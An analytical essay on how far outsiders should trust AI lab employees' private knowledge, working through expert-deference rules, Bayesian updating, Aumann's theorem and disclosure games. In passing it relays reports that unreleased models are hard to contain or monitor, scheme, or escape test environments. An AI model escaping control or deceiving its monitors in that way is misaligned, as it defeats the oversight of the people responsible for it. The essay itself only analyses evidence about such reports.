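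A few internal models seem to have been barely ahead of public ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a chart of Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 that included some unreleased models without their real names. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of these have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. At the chart's recent pace of 29 points a year, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks the models in each pair are different versions of the same pretrained model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

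Months may become a poor measure of employees' lead over the public if companies stop releasing their best models. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected labs to keep models capable of doing AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought that a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would then be using weaker models and might never get access to the internal one.

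### Whether 2.5 months is still right

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition was forcing companies to release models sooner. He thought it might grow again once a company pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release anything, and even the gossip might stop, at the time when outsiders most needed to know what was going on.

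By the end of 2026 there were signs that the gap had begun to grow. Mills's sources described unreleased models as far more powerful than the released ones, but the article gave no measurement of the difference. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that the gap will widen by default. Before a public release, a company has to build safeguards and an interface, make secure arrangements with cloud providers, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as slide design. This slows work on the next model. Patel also thinks that a company close to superintelligence would expect to earn more by getting there first than by selling its current models, and might fear a public backlash if each release threatened more jobs. These are good reasons to expect a wider gap, but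 Patel is reasoning from incentives and doesn't measure the gap either.

Even if the delay in months stays the same, it may cover more progress. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, 2.5 months cover as much progress as five months used to. Across METR's range, they cover what used to take about three to seven and a half months. An outsider could fall twice as far behind while Shlegeris's n stayed at 2.5, because a crystal ball would also reveal more per month.

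METR's estimate also changed forecasts at the AI Futures Project, an outside group that follows AI progress closely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reports that the group's most bullish member had previously given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After seeing the estimate, all the members thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. If facts about one company's speed can change well-informed outsiders' forecasts that much, the people who had those facts earlier may have had a bigger advantage than Shlegeris thought.

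But it isn't clear that the facts were private. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that anyone could see Anthropic's progress speed up in late 2025 from a public index of benchmark scores, without data on internal models. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the recent jump in OpenAI's pretraining results also fits what outsiders already knew, including public remarks that a new model had brought together two years of research. On this account, the forecasters changed their minds mainly because someone they trusted had interpreted the evidence for them, and the insiders' lead was smaller than the forecasters' reaction suggests.

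On balance, 2.5 months was a reasonable estimate for someone like Shlegeris in May but is probably too low for him by December, at least for what the best models can do and how hard they are to control. There is less reason to revise his view of algorithms. Four or five months would fit the reports about as well, and the reports are too imprecise to settle which estimate is better.

### The AI expectations gap

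In August 2026, Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions about AI (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the design of the two surveys. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff from 9 to 12 August, received 1,334 responses from all departments, and did not weight them. The capability questions covered eight tasks, from everyday email to a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional,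 whether or not anyone would use it for that. Half the public sample answered about 2027 and the other half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030.

The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded these respondents from the results for that question. Staff had no such option but could skip a question. Counting the undecided as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 lowers the public figure from 39% to between 31% and 34% and widens the gap with staff.

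The groups differed almost as much about their own jobs. Employed US adults expected on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the US growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

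### How much of the gap private evidence explains

Some of the gap between 91% and 39% may exist because staff have seen secret models. Staff can know about results that the company hasn't announced, and a researcher who had watched an internal model solve a hard scientific problem would have good reason to expect more.

The survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap inside information explains. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, about five weeks later, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, or about one percentage point a week. If inside information gives employees 2.5 months of foresight, and public opinion kept changing at that rate, the foresight would account for about 11 points of a 52-point gap. Five months would account for about 22. Both assumptions could be wrong, because some of the September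 rise may be noise and an ordinary adult is further behind insiders than Shlegeris is. But much of that adult's disadvantage comes from not having read published research, which isn't private evidence.

Staff and the public rate today's AI similarly, which also suggests, though not conclusively, that staff aren't relying on secret knowledge of much stronger models. If they were, one might expect them to rate today's AI higher than the public does. But staff may have answered with released models in mind, or the public may overrate those models and have given similar answers by luck.

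Daily experience probably explains more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reports that in August, AI agents at the company worked interactively for six times as many hours as its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said a task suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Beliefs about time saved also contributed most to the difference in implied growth. People learn about time savings by using the tools, and other companies can buy many of the same tools, though some of the staff's experience may be with models that nobody else can use.

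Sacher and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They infer that staff and the public share a similar theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of what AI can do. The answers fit that inference, but they could also reflect expectations that staff already had when they joined. People who think AI will soon make great discoveries are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and the survey didn't record what staff thought beforehand.

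The question may exaggerate the disagreement because it recorded whether people expected the discovery by 2030, so best guesses of 2029 and 2031 count as opposite answers. Someone who thinks the discovery barely more likely than not can also give the same answer as someone who is certain, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that staff are 91% confident. The cut-off can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the answers about working hours had no such cut-off and were also far apart.

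The staff came from every department, which also matters. Suppose a third of the respondents were researchers and every one of them expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Then about 86% of the others must have expected it too, including people in sales, law and recruitment who may never see a raw test result. They could have picked up the view from colleagues who do see the results, formed it by using AI all day, or held it before they applied. Comparing departments would help distinguish these explanations. So would surveying people who use AI as heavily as Anthropic's staff but work elsewhere, because they would have most of the same experience but none of the private evidence.

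## The argument for deferring to insiders

If insiders know more than outsiders about an unreleased model, an outsider could believe whatever the insiders believe about it. The argument for doing so is that an insider has all the outsider's evidence and more, judges it competently, and sincerely reports the conclusion. The insider's credence is therefore better founded than the outsider's, and the outsider would do best to adopt it. People reason this way about doctors and weather forecasters all the time, mostly with good results.

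The argument depends on the insider knowing everything the outsider knows, judging the evidence well, and being fully honest. Any of these conditions can fail. We assume for now that the insider is honest, because the other two conditions are hard enough to meet.

### The deference rule

Philosophers usually write the rule for deference like this:

P(h | the insider's credence in h is x) = x

Here h is the disputed claim, P is the outsider's credence before hearing from the insider, and the vertical bar means "given that". An outsider who follows the rule and learns that the insider is 70% confident in h becomes 70% confident too. Some philosophers and statisticians define an expert as someone to whom the rule applies. Roussos (2020) remarks in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that this definition doesn't help anyone find out who the experts are.

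Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, gives two conditions under which all the existing principles of expert deference lead to this rule: the expert has all your evidence and more, and she is certain of what her own credences are. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes the simplest case, in which the expert started out with the same probabilities as you and has since observed more. Her credence is the one you would have if you had seen what she has seen, so it would be odd not to adopt it. However, few insiders started out with an outsider's probabilities, and this difference matters a lot.

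A good record can also justify the rule. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Roussos points out that deferring to an expert without such a record means treating her as if she were calibrated. Roussos thinks this can still be reasonable, because the expert is often the best guide available and we don't know whether her forecasts are too high or too low. Lab employees seldom publish probabilities, so outsiders who defer to them nearly always rely on this second-best justification.

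Even a good adviser doesn't deserve complete deference. Elga would believe his local forecaster if she were confident of snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. He adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain you have picked well. So the rule holds at best within some range of believable claims, and with AI it is hard to say where that range ends. In 2020 many sensible people would have thought it just as crazy to predict that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within six years.

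### More information or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished in 2004 between two reasons for deferring to someone. A database-expert deserves deference because she has more information than you, and an analyst-expert because she is better at working out what conclusions information supports. One person can be both, but needn't be. Elga illustrates the same distinction with a forecaster who has plenty of meteorological data but whose forecast nobody should adopt, because she is very drunk.

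Elga also gives a formula for an adviser whose judgement you trust but who doesn't know something that you know. He calls such an adviser a guru:

P(h | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(h | X)

This is Elga's rule about the forecaster and the cloud-seeding, with X standing for your extra information.

Insiders are clearly database-experts on the results of internal tests. Whether they are also the better analysts depends on the question. Someone who has read thousands of model transcripts is probably better than an outsider at telling a model that is scheming from one that is confused. But the same person may not be especially good at predicting how Congress will react or how a capable model will affect employment, and an economist could well draw better conclusions from less data. Some researchers who study the control of AI systems work at labs and others don't, and the ones at labs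 are probably not much better at reasoning.

An outsider would therefore like to take the data from the insider and the analysis from whoever is good at it. She can do that if the insider describes what happened in the test. If the insider says only "I'm 70% sure we will lose control of these systems", that number combines the data with the insider's analysis, and she can't separate them.

### From 20% to 67%

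An outsider can treat the insider's report as evidence and work out how much it should change her own credence, instead of adopting the insider's. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the statistical work on this method, traces it to Morris, who wrote in 1974 that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment. The outsider needs to estimate how likely the expert would be to give this report if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Those two estimates are her model of the expert's credibility. If she thinks the expert is hopeless, they will be about equal and the report will barely change her credence.

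Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model can do X, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without help. An honest insider who has seen the test results tells her that it can. The outsider estimates that if the model can do X, there is an 80% chance that such an insider would report success. The chance is below 100% because a capable model can have bad luck in a test or hide its ability. If the model can't do X, she estimates a 10% chance of the same report, since the test may have been too easy or the staff may have misread the result.

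The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so her new credence is 67%. One can get the same answer by imagining 100 claims like this one. Twenty are true, and honest insiders report success for 16 of them. Eighty are false, and insiders report success for 8. Of the 24 reports of success, 16 are correct. (An insider with something to gain from the claim might report success more often when it was false, and the ratio would then be lower.)

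Before the insider answers, the outsider knows that the answer will change her credence, but not in which direction. If the insider looked at the results and did not report success, the outsider's credence would fall to 4 in 76, or about 5%. She has a 24% chance of ending up at 67% and a 76% chance of ending up at 5%, which averages to 20%, where she started. The expected credence always equals the starting credence. In betting terms, as *On Individual Risk* puts it, merely knowing that an expert exists should not change the odds you would offer. So the fact that labs hold results nobody else has seen is no reason to be more or less worried unless one has at least a hint of what the results are.

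The calculation and the deference rule sometimes agree. If the insider also started at 20%, knows only this one test result, and trusts the test as much as the outsider does, the insider will be 67% confident too. But an insider who started at 50% would have odds of 8 to 1 after seeing the same test, which is 89%. An outsider who adopts that number adopts the insider's starting point along with the test result. If she knows the starting point, she can work out the factor of 8, apply it to her own starting odds, and get 67% again.

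Whether she should strip it out depends on why the insider started at 50%. A careful reading of the public research would be a good reason to start there, and she might want to benefit from it. But the 50% might also reflect the ordinary optimism of people who apply for jobs at AI companies.

Roussos doubts that a real person should respond to experts by doing this sort of calculation. Suppose your weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. You have probably never considered the possibility, so you have no prior credence to update and no opinion about how likely the app was to give exactly that figure. Even if you have a vague prior, it seems a poor reason to lower the forecast. Roussos asks, "what do you know about hurricanes, anyway?" The outsider's 20% may likewise be little more than a guess. If she had guessed 5%, the insider's report would have raised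 her credence only to 30%, and if she had guessed 50%, to 89%. The figures of 0.8 and 0.1 are no better supported. *Learning from Experts* lists the shortage of evidence about how experts have performed as one of the main difficulties with the method.

Roussos proposes that the listener adopt the expert's credence directly and then adjust her other beliefs to fit, using a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose an official thinks a serious attack on a power grid within a year is 30% likely if the model can do X and 5% likely if it can't. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can do X, her credence in an attack is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%. If she then adopts an insider's credence of 67% that it can, her credence in an attack rises to about 22%. She has deferred to the insider about what the model can do, but the 30% and the 5% are still her own estimates.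 An insider who is sure that the model can do X may also be sure that an attack will follow, but she can accept his view of the model's abilities without accepting his prediction of an attack.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people must assign the same probability to a claim, however different their private evidence is. They need to start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly. Their current credences in the claim also need to be common knowledge, which means that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on.

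The proof is simple. Suppose it is common knowledge that the insider's credence in h is 70% and the outsider's is 40%. Then the insider's credence is 70% in every possibility that their common knowledge leaves open, so the probability of h averaged over those possibilities is 70%. The same reasoning applied to the outsider gives 40%. But they started from the same prior and are averaging over the same possibilities, so the two averages must be equal.

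Aumann's proof doesn't explain how people would come to agree. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if there are finitely many things each person could have observed, the two can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their current credences, without ever describing their evidence.

Suppose someone rolls a die under a cup. An insider learns only whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). An outsider learns only which pair it belongs to (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6). Each knows what kind of information the other has, and both want to know whether the number is either of two numbers, 1 or 4. The number is 1.

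1. The insider knows that the number is low and says "one third". A high number would have led to the same answer, so the outsider learns nothing.
2. The outsider knows that it is 1 or 2 and says "one half". With 5–6 she would have said "zero". This tells the insider nothing new, but an insider who had seen a high number would now know that it was 4.
3. The insider still has 1, 2 and 3 to choose from and repeats "one third", which shows that the number isn't high. The outsider already knew that, but if she had seen 3–4, she would have learned it only now.
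4. The outsider repeats "one half". If she had seen 3–4, only 3 would have been left and she would have said "zero". The insider can now rule out 3.
5. The insider is left with 1 and 2, and says "one half".

The insider needed those two rounds of seeming repetition to rule out 3. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the players have used all their evidence. If two people each see one of two tossed coins and want to know whether the coins match, both will say the probability is one half. They agree at once, although they could have settled the question by telling each other what they saw.

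If insiders and outsiders satisfied Aumann's conditions, they could not keep disagreeing merely because the insiders had seen more. An outsider who attributes the disagreement to different evidence has explained why they differed at first, but not why she still disagrees after hearing what the insiders think. The same is true of an insider who dismisses critics because they haven't seen the results. Many of those critics know that the labs have private results and that the people who have seen them are worried. If they remain unconvinced, they must have some reason to distrust the insiders' judgement, and the insiders ought to find out what it is.

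In practice, all the conditions fail to some degree. Insiders and outsiders start from different priors, which can keep them apart for a very long time. For example, two people who start at 20% and 50% and see the same test might end up at 67% and 89%. Each side also suspects the other of reasoning badly. Their credences are far from common knowledge, because the researcher who spoke to Mills will never hear what a reader in some ministry made of the quotation, so the exchange stops after the first step. Mills's sources also gave no numbers, and "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" could mean a credence of 60% or 99%.

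People can therefore accept Aumann's theorem and still disagree with the insiders, but if the disagreement lasts, something besides private evidence must explain it. For AI, the most likely explanation is that people had very different expectations about the technology before any of the tests took place.

### Two dozen sources

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which sounds far more convincing than speaking to one. If the reports were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 8, two would raise the outsider's probability from 20% to 94%. Twenty-four would give odds of more than a billion trillion to one, which is far more confidence than anyone should take from a news article.

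It is a mistake to treat the reports as independent. Suppose all 24 sources are honestly describing the same test. If the test was too easy, all 24 will be wrong. When the only possible error is in the test, 24 reports provide exactly as much evidence as one, and the outsider should stay at 67%.

So an outsider can hear identical reports and rightly draw different conclusions from them. If two insiders are each 67% confident because of the same test, she should be at 67% too. If they reached 67% through two separate tests with unrelated flaws, she should be at 94%. As *On Individual Risk* explains, the right way to combine experts' estimates depends on how much information the experts share, and the result will typically differ from each expert's own figure even when they all agree. The deference rule doesn't account for this. Roussos considers it a defect that the rule prescribes the same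 response to one expert's report as to the unanimous reports of many. Elga notes that his own view would also have to account for how independently people reached their conclusions, but he sets this complication aside.

Extra witnesses to one test still have some value, because they make it less likely that the reported result is due to somebody mishearing or exaggerating. Suppose each source says the model succeeded with probability 0.9 if it passed the test, and with probability 0.05 if it failed. One such source raises the outsider's confidence that the model can do X from 20% to 57%, and a second raises it to 66%. The next twenty-two together add less than one percentage point. By then she is practically certain that the model passed, and her remaining doubt is about whether passing means that it can do X.

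Mills describes the sources as "familiar with the internal debates", but someone can be familiar with the debates without having seen the tests. Some sources may have only heard about the results from a colleague, and a secondhand account adds even less evidence than another eyewitness would. The sources also weren't a random sample. At Anthropic alone, 1,334 employees answered a survey in August, and a reporter could probably find two dozen worried people at companies of that size in any month.

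On the other hand, the sources come from two companies with different models and test teams. That doesn't help much with a claim about a single model, since a test at Anthropic is little evidence of what OpenAI's newest system can do. It helps more with a general claim, such as that models become harder to monitor as reinforcement learning makes them more capable. If both labs found this separately, their results would be roughly independent evidence, though the labs train and test their models in similar ways and could have made the same mistake. An outsider would learn more from knowing how many separate tests the article is based on than from knowing that it had thirty sources rather than twenty-five.

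### Distorted judgement at the labs

An outsider could accept that insiders have better evidence and still refuse to defer to them, because working at a lab makes people worse at analyzing it. Some lab employees say this themselves. In 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the way labs reason about safety research is "extremely distorted", and that people deciding where to work should count this against working at a lab.

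Some of the distortions on Gao's list are ordinary incentives. Researchers have reasons to prefer work that makes models more capable or that can go into a product, and to avoid thinking too hard about whether a safety method that works today will keep working on much stronger models. Staff come to see the company's success as good in itself, and Gao, who works for Anthropic's main rival, thinks Anthropic is especially bad in this respect. Staff can also easily justify their jobs by the tiny improvements they make to something very big, and so never attempt anything ambitious.

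Others concern how staff weigh evidence. Lab researchers trust what they can see far more than abstract arguments, though Gao thinks some outsiders would benefit from doing this a little more. Lab researchers also overestimate the value of knowledge inside labs and underestimate the work done elsewhere. If so, an insider who says "you would agree with me if you had seen what I have seen" is sincere but probably exaggerating.

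As evidence, Gao says that typical lab employees often predict less AI progress than actually occurs, and fewer frightening alignment failures, which he doesn't think is a coincidence. He gave no figures, and someone replied that plenty of people outside the labs make the same mistakes about progress. But if he is right, lab employees usually err towards complacency. A reassuring statement from an insider would then deserve less weight than it seems to, and an alarmed one more, because the alarm comes from someone who would tend to underrate the danger. On this point at least, Gao's remarks are a reason to take the employees in Mills's article more seriously.

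Another participant in the discussion suggested a more specific distortion. Employees often describe a newly released model as well aligned, perhaps partly because they compare it with internal models that behave much worse. Their private evidence would then mislead them by changing what they regard as normal.

The best-known account of how secret information affects judgement is a warning that Daniel Ellsberg gave Henry Kissinger in 1968, when Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg was a defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the Vietnam War. He told Kissinger that once he got used to reading secret intelligence, he would forget ever having been without it and think everyone who lacked it was a fool. Ellsberg said it would take him two or three years to discover how much the secret material left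 out, how often it was wrong, and that it could mislead him as badly as the *New York Times* could.

In the meantime he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without a clearance. While listening, he would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said the exercise is so "torturous" that people give it up and stop listening. He had watched this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

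An insider should treat an outsider with good judgement as one of Elga's gurus, and ask what the outsider would think if they knew what the insider knows. Ellsberg found this question so tiring that he thought people with secrets soon stop asking it. If he is right, they then lose the benefit of every good analyst who doesn't know their secrets.

By Ellsberg's account, the warning didn't work. In 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia, he urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger doubted there was anything to learn from them, saying that his administration made policy very differently and had gone into Cambodia for very complicated reasons. Ellsberg replied that every rotten decision about Vietnam in the past twenty years had been made for very complicated reasons, pretty much the same ones each time. Later in the conversation Kissinger dismissed some people's views, saying they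 "didn't have clearances".

The comparison with AI labs isn't perfect. Kissinger could not check the reports he read about foreign governments, while a researcher who doubts a test result can often rerun the test. Lab staff also talk constantly with outside researchers, whereas officials with clearances could not discuss their secrets with outsiders. Still, one commenter in the discussion of Gao's remarks said that Ellsberg's description matched their own experience exactly, and that the vast majority of lab employees have been there for less than two or three years. Most of them would then still be at the stage where the secrets seem to explain everything.

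Defenders of the insiders can answer that outsiders' judgement is distorted too, and Gao agrees. He thinks LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, distorts judgement in roughly the opposite direction from the labs, though he considers it much closer to sane. He doubts anyone can find a place with little distortion, and recommends spending time in both and trying to correct for both. Universities and newspapers surely distort judgement as well. An academic who made her name arguing that language models can't reason, for example, has as much reason to dismiss a surprising result as any employee has to be impressed by it.

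Meeting in the middle isn't a safe solution either. One of Gao's critics observed that it is very easy to think you're in the middle if you haven't decided beforehand where the two ends are. The critic also suspected that the labs are more distorted than their surroundings, but admitted that this is hard to demonstrate to anyone who doesn't already believe it, and that each side can accuse the other of distortion about equally well.

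The objection weakens the case for adopting insiders' credences wholesale, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt that insiders are the better analysts. It does little to discredit what insiders report having seen, since a person with bad judgement about the future of civilisation can still know whether a model got out of its test environment.

### When insiders disagree with each other

An outsider who defers to insiders has to choose which ones, since some of those in Mills's article think the control problem can be fixed and others want training to stop. Several employees also told Mills that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, although those executives can presumably see any result they ask for.

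The deference rule doesn't help her choose. Roussos points out that if she defers to each insider in turn, she will believe whichever one she spoke to last. She might instead plan to adopt an insider's credence when she hears from only one, and average their credences when she hears from two who differ. Gallow proves that this plan is inconsistent unless she is certain that the insiders will never differ.

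Let A and B be the credences that two insiders will report, and suppose she gives them weights α and β, which add up to 1. If she hears only that A = a, her plan is to have credence a. But her credence at that point must also equal her average over everything the other insider might say:

a = αa + β × E[B | A = a]

The last term is what she expects the other insider to report, given that this one said a. The equation holds only if that is a as well. By the same reasoning, if she hears only B = b, she must expect A to be b. It follows that E[AB] = E[A²] = E[B²], and therefore:

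E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if she is certain that A and B are equal.

When one forecaster says something extreme, we usually expect the next one to be a little less extreme, and the plan doesn't allow for this. Gallow identifies two solutions. The outsider can rank the insiders and let one overrule the other, or she can stop deferring completely to any one of them. Outsiders rarely have good grounds for ranking lab employees, so the second is usually the better choice, and it affects what she should believe even when she has heard from only one insider. Suppose an insider tells her that he is 90% sure the control problem has no solution, and she expects that another insider, picked at random, would say 60%. If she gives them equal weight, she should settle on 75%.

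In Mills's account, both camps of insiders seem to accept that the newest models are hard to control in tests, but they disagree about whether researchers will find a solution and what companies should do until then. They have roughly the same data on those questions and analyse it differently, so the outsider gains little from their being database-experts. She would need to know which of them are the better analysts, and she can't learn that from the fact that they have access to the tests.

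Some of the disagreement may be about values rather than credences. Two employees could both put the chance of losing control at 10% and still disagree, because one thinks the risk is worth running for new medicines and the other thinks it is monstrous. Deferring to their credences would not settle that question, and an official or a voter is as entitled to a view on it as anyone at a lab.

The private evidence could be strong even though it hasn't persuaded every insider who has seen it. Suppose that outsiders' credences in some danger range from 5% to 60%, and insiders' from 30% to 85%. The insiders disagree with each other as much as the outsiders do, but their range is 25 points higher. The evidence may have moved every insider a long way without bringing them closer together, just as the same test moved one person from 20% to 67% and another from 50% to 89%. To find out, we would need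 to know what the insiders believed before they saw the evidence. Some of Shlegeris's acquaintances changed their views moderately after joining a company and others hardly at all, which is a small clue.

An outsider can learn more by asking each camp what it expects to see next. If those who think the problem can be fixed expect a particular monitoring method to work on the next model, and those who want to stop training expect it to fail, the result will be evidence about which camp has the better analysts. If both camps expect the same results and still disagree, more access to the labs' data probably won't settle the matter for the outsider either.

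## Claims that outsiders cannot verify

The outsider who raised her credence from 20% to 67% on an honest insider's word couldn't check the claim, but her estimates already allowed for that. She gave a 10% chance that the insider would report success even if the model couldn't do X, which covers honest mistakes that no outsider would catch. If the insider is honest, she doesn't need to lower her credence below 67% to account for being unable to check the claim.

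She loses the chance to improve her estimate later. Suppose the insider had published the test logs, and outside researchers would expose half of all false reports within a month and never wrongly reject a true one. If nobody finds a fault in that time, the chance of a false report being made and surviving the month is 5%, rather than the 10% chance of its being made at all. The likelihood ratio doubles to 16, and her credence rises to 80%. If somebody does find a fault, her credence falls to zero. If nobody can check the claim, her credence stays at 67%, and the insider can't raise it by pointing out that nobody has refuted the claim.

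She also can't learn how far to trust the speaker. Ten checkable claims would give him a track record, but after ten uncheckable ones her figure of 10% is still as much of a guess as it was at the start. The speaker also knows that nobody will catch him if he lies, which matters once we stop assuming that he is honest.

### Cheap talk

If a friend phones to say she is at the north door of the station, you go to the north door. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. You can rely on it here because you both want to meet, but it would be worthless if she were trying to avoid you.

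Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. If their interests differ, then in equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The range can be narrower the more closely their interests agree.

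Suppose a test gives a model a danger score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and only an insider sees the result. An official wants to set the strictness of the safeguards to match the score. The insider wants it set 10 points higher, perhaps only because he gives more weight to future generations. If the official trusted his reports, the insider would report a score of 60 as 70. Once the official learned to subtract 10, the insider would report 80 instead, and before long the official could infer nothing from the numbers.

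He can still tell her something if he says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 30. She then chooses the middle of the range he names, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An insider who saw exactly 30 would like her to choose 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He is better off saying "low" if his score is below 30 and "high" if it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

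If the insider wants b points more than the official does, the line falls at 50 − 2b. If b is 25 or more, nothing he says can inform her. If b is 1, he can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges.

In this model, vague language isn't a sign of dishonesty. When Anthropic called its Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", a precise figure that nobody could check might not have told a wary reader much more. But outsiders don't know b. A company addresses investors, regulators and job applicants with the same statement, and it may have commercial reasons to push them in different directions. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the official ignores everything and the insider, knowing this, doesn't bother to choose his words. An outsider who treats every statement from a lab as hype gives the labs less reason to word their statements carefully.

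### Why silence can count against a speaker

Cheap talk is one of two standard ways to model direct communication. The other is verifiable disclosure, in which, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began this work separately in 1981, and it leads to a surprisingly strong conclusion about people who keep quiet.

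*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any, because of truth-in-advertising laws or because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she should assume that it is very unfavourable, so his best response is to reveal everything.

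Suppose many companies each have a test result between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and each wants outsiders to think its result is high. If outsiders assume that a silent company has an average result, 50, every company above 50 will publish. The silent companies now average 25, so outsiders lower their assumption to match, and every company above 25 publishes. The average of those left falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In the end, only a company with a zero has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can correctly infer that any silent company has a zero.

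This goes too far for most real cases, because some people can't show their evidence or don't have any. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye studied managers who may have no information to disclose. Investors can't distinguish managers who have nothing to disclose from those who are hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without being found out.

The arithmetic is the same whatever stops a company from disclosing, provided it has nothing to do with how good the result is. Let p be the share of companies that can't disclose, and t the result outsiders should assume when a company is silent. A company that can disclose will do so if its result is above t. The silent companies are then the share p, whose results average 50, and those of the rest with results below t, which average t/2. Their overall average has to equal t:

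t = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (t/100)]

Solving for t gives:

t = 100√p / (1 + √p)

If a quarter of companies can't disclose their results, t is 33. In a group of 400 companies, for example, 100 can't disclose, and their results average 50. Of the 300 that can, the 100 with results below 33 stay silent, and their results average about 17. The 200 silent companies therefore average 33, and half of them are withholding results they could disclose. Outsiders should estimate a silent company's result at 9 if only 1% of companies can't disclose, and at 41 if half can't.

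Suppose instead that the quarter of companies that can't disclose their results are exactly those with results above 75, perhaps because the test measures hacking ability and publishing the proof would be dangerous. By the same reasoning, an outsider would then estimate a silent company's result at about 46 rather than 33. The outsider therefore needs to know which companies have a good reason not to disclose, as well as how many.

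### Whether people are sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure argument in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In the main sessions, 324 participants each played 45 rounds.

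If everyone had followed Milgrom's reasoning, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have taken silence to mean 1. Senders actually reported about 95% of the fours and fives, but only 44.5% of the twos. Receivers treated silence as bad news but underestimated how bad it was. Those who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when the sender said nothing, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the true average was 2.6.

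The mistake was hard to correct. Receivers did no better when Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten, or when they showed players, late in the session, how often senders had reported each number. Some people who hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers. Telling everyone the actual number after every round did work. By the last 15 rounds, receivers who had this feedback hardly overestimated.

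Outsiders who follow AI companies are more like the players without feedback, because they seldom find out what a company was keeping quiet about. Unlike a receiver with a blank screen, who knew that the sender had seen a number, an outsider often doesn't know that a test took place, so she has no reason to suspect that a result is being withheld.

### Reasons for an AI company's silence

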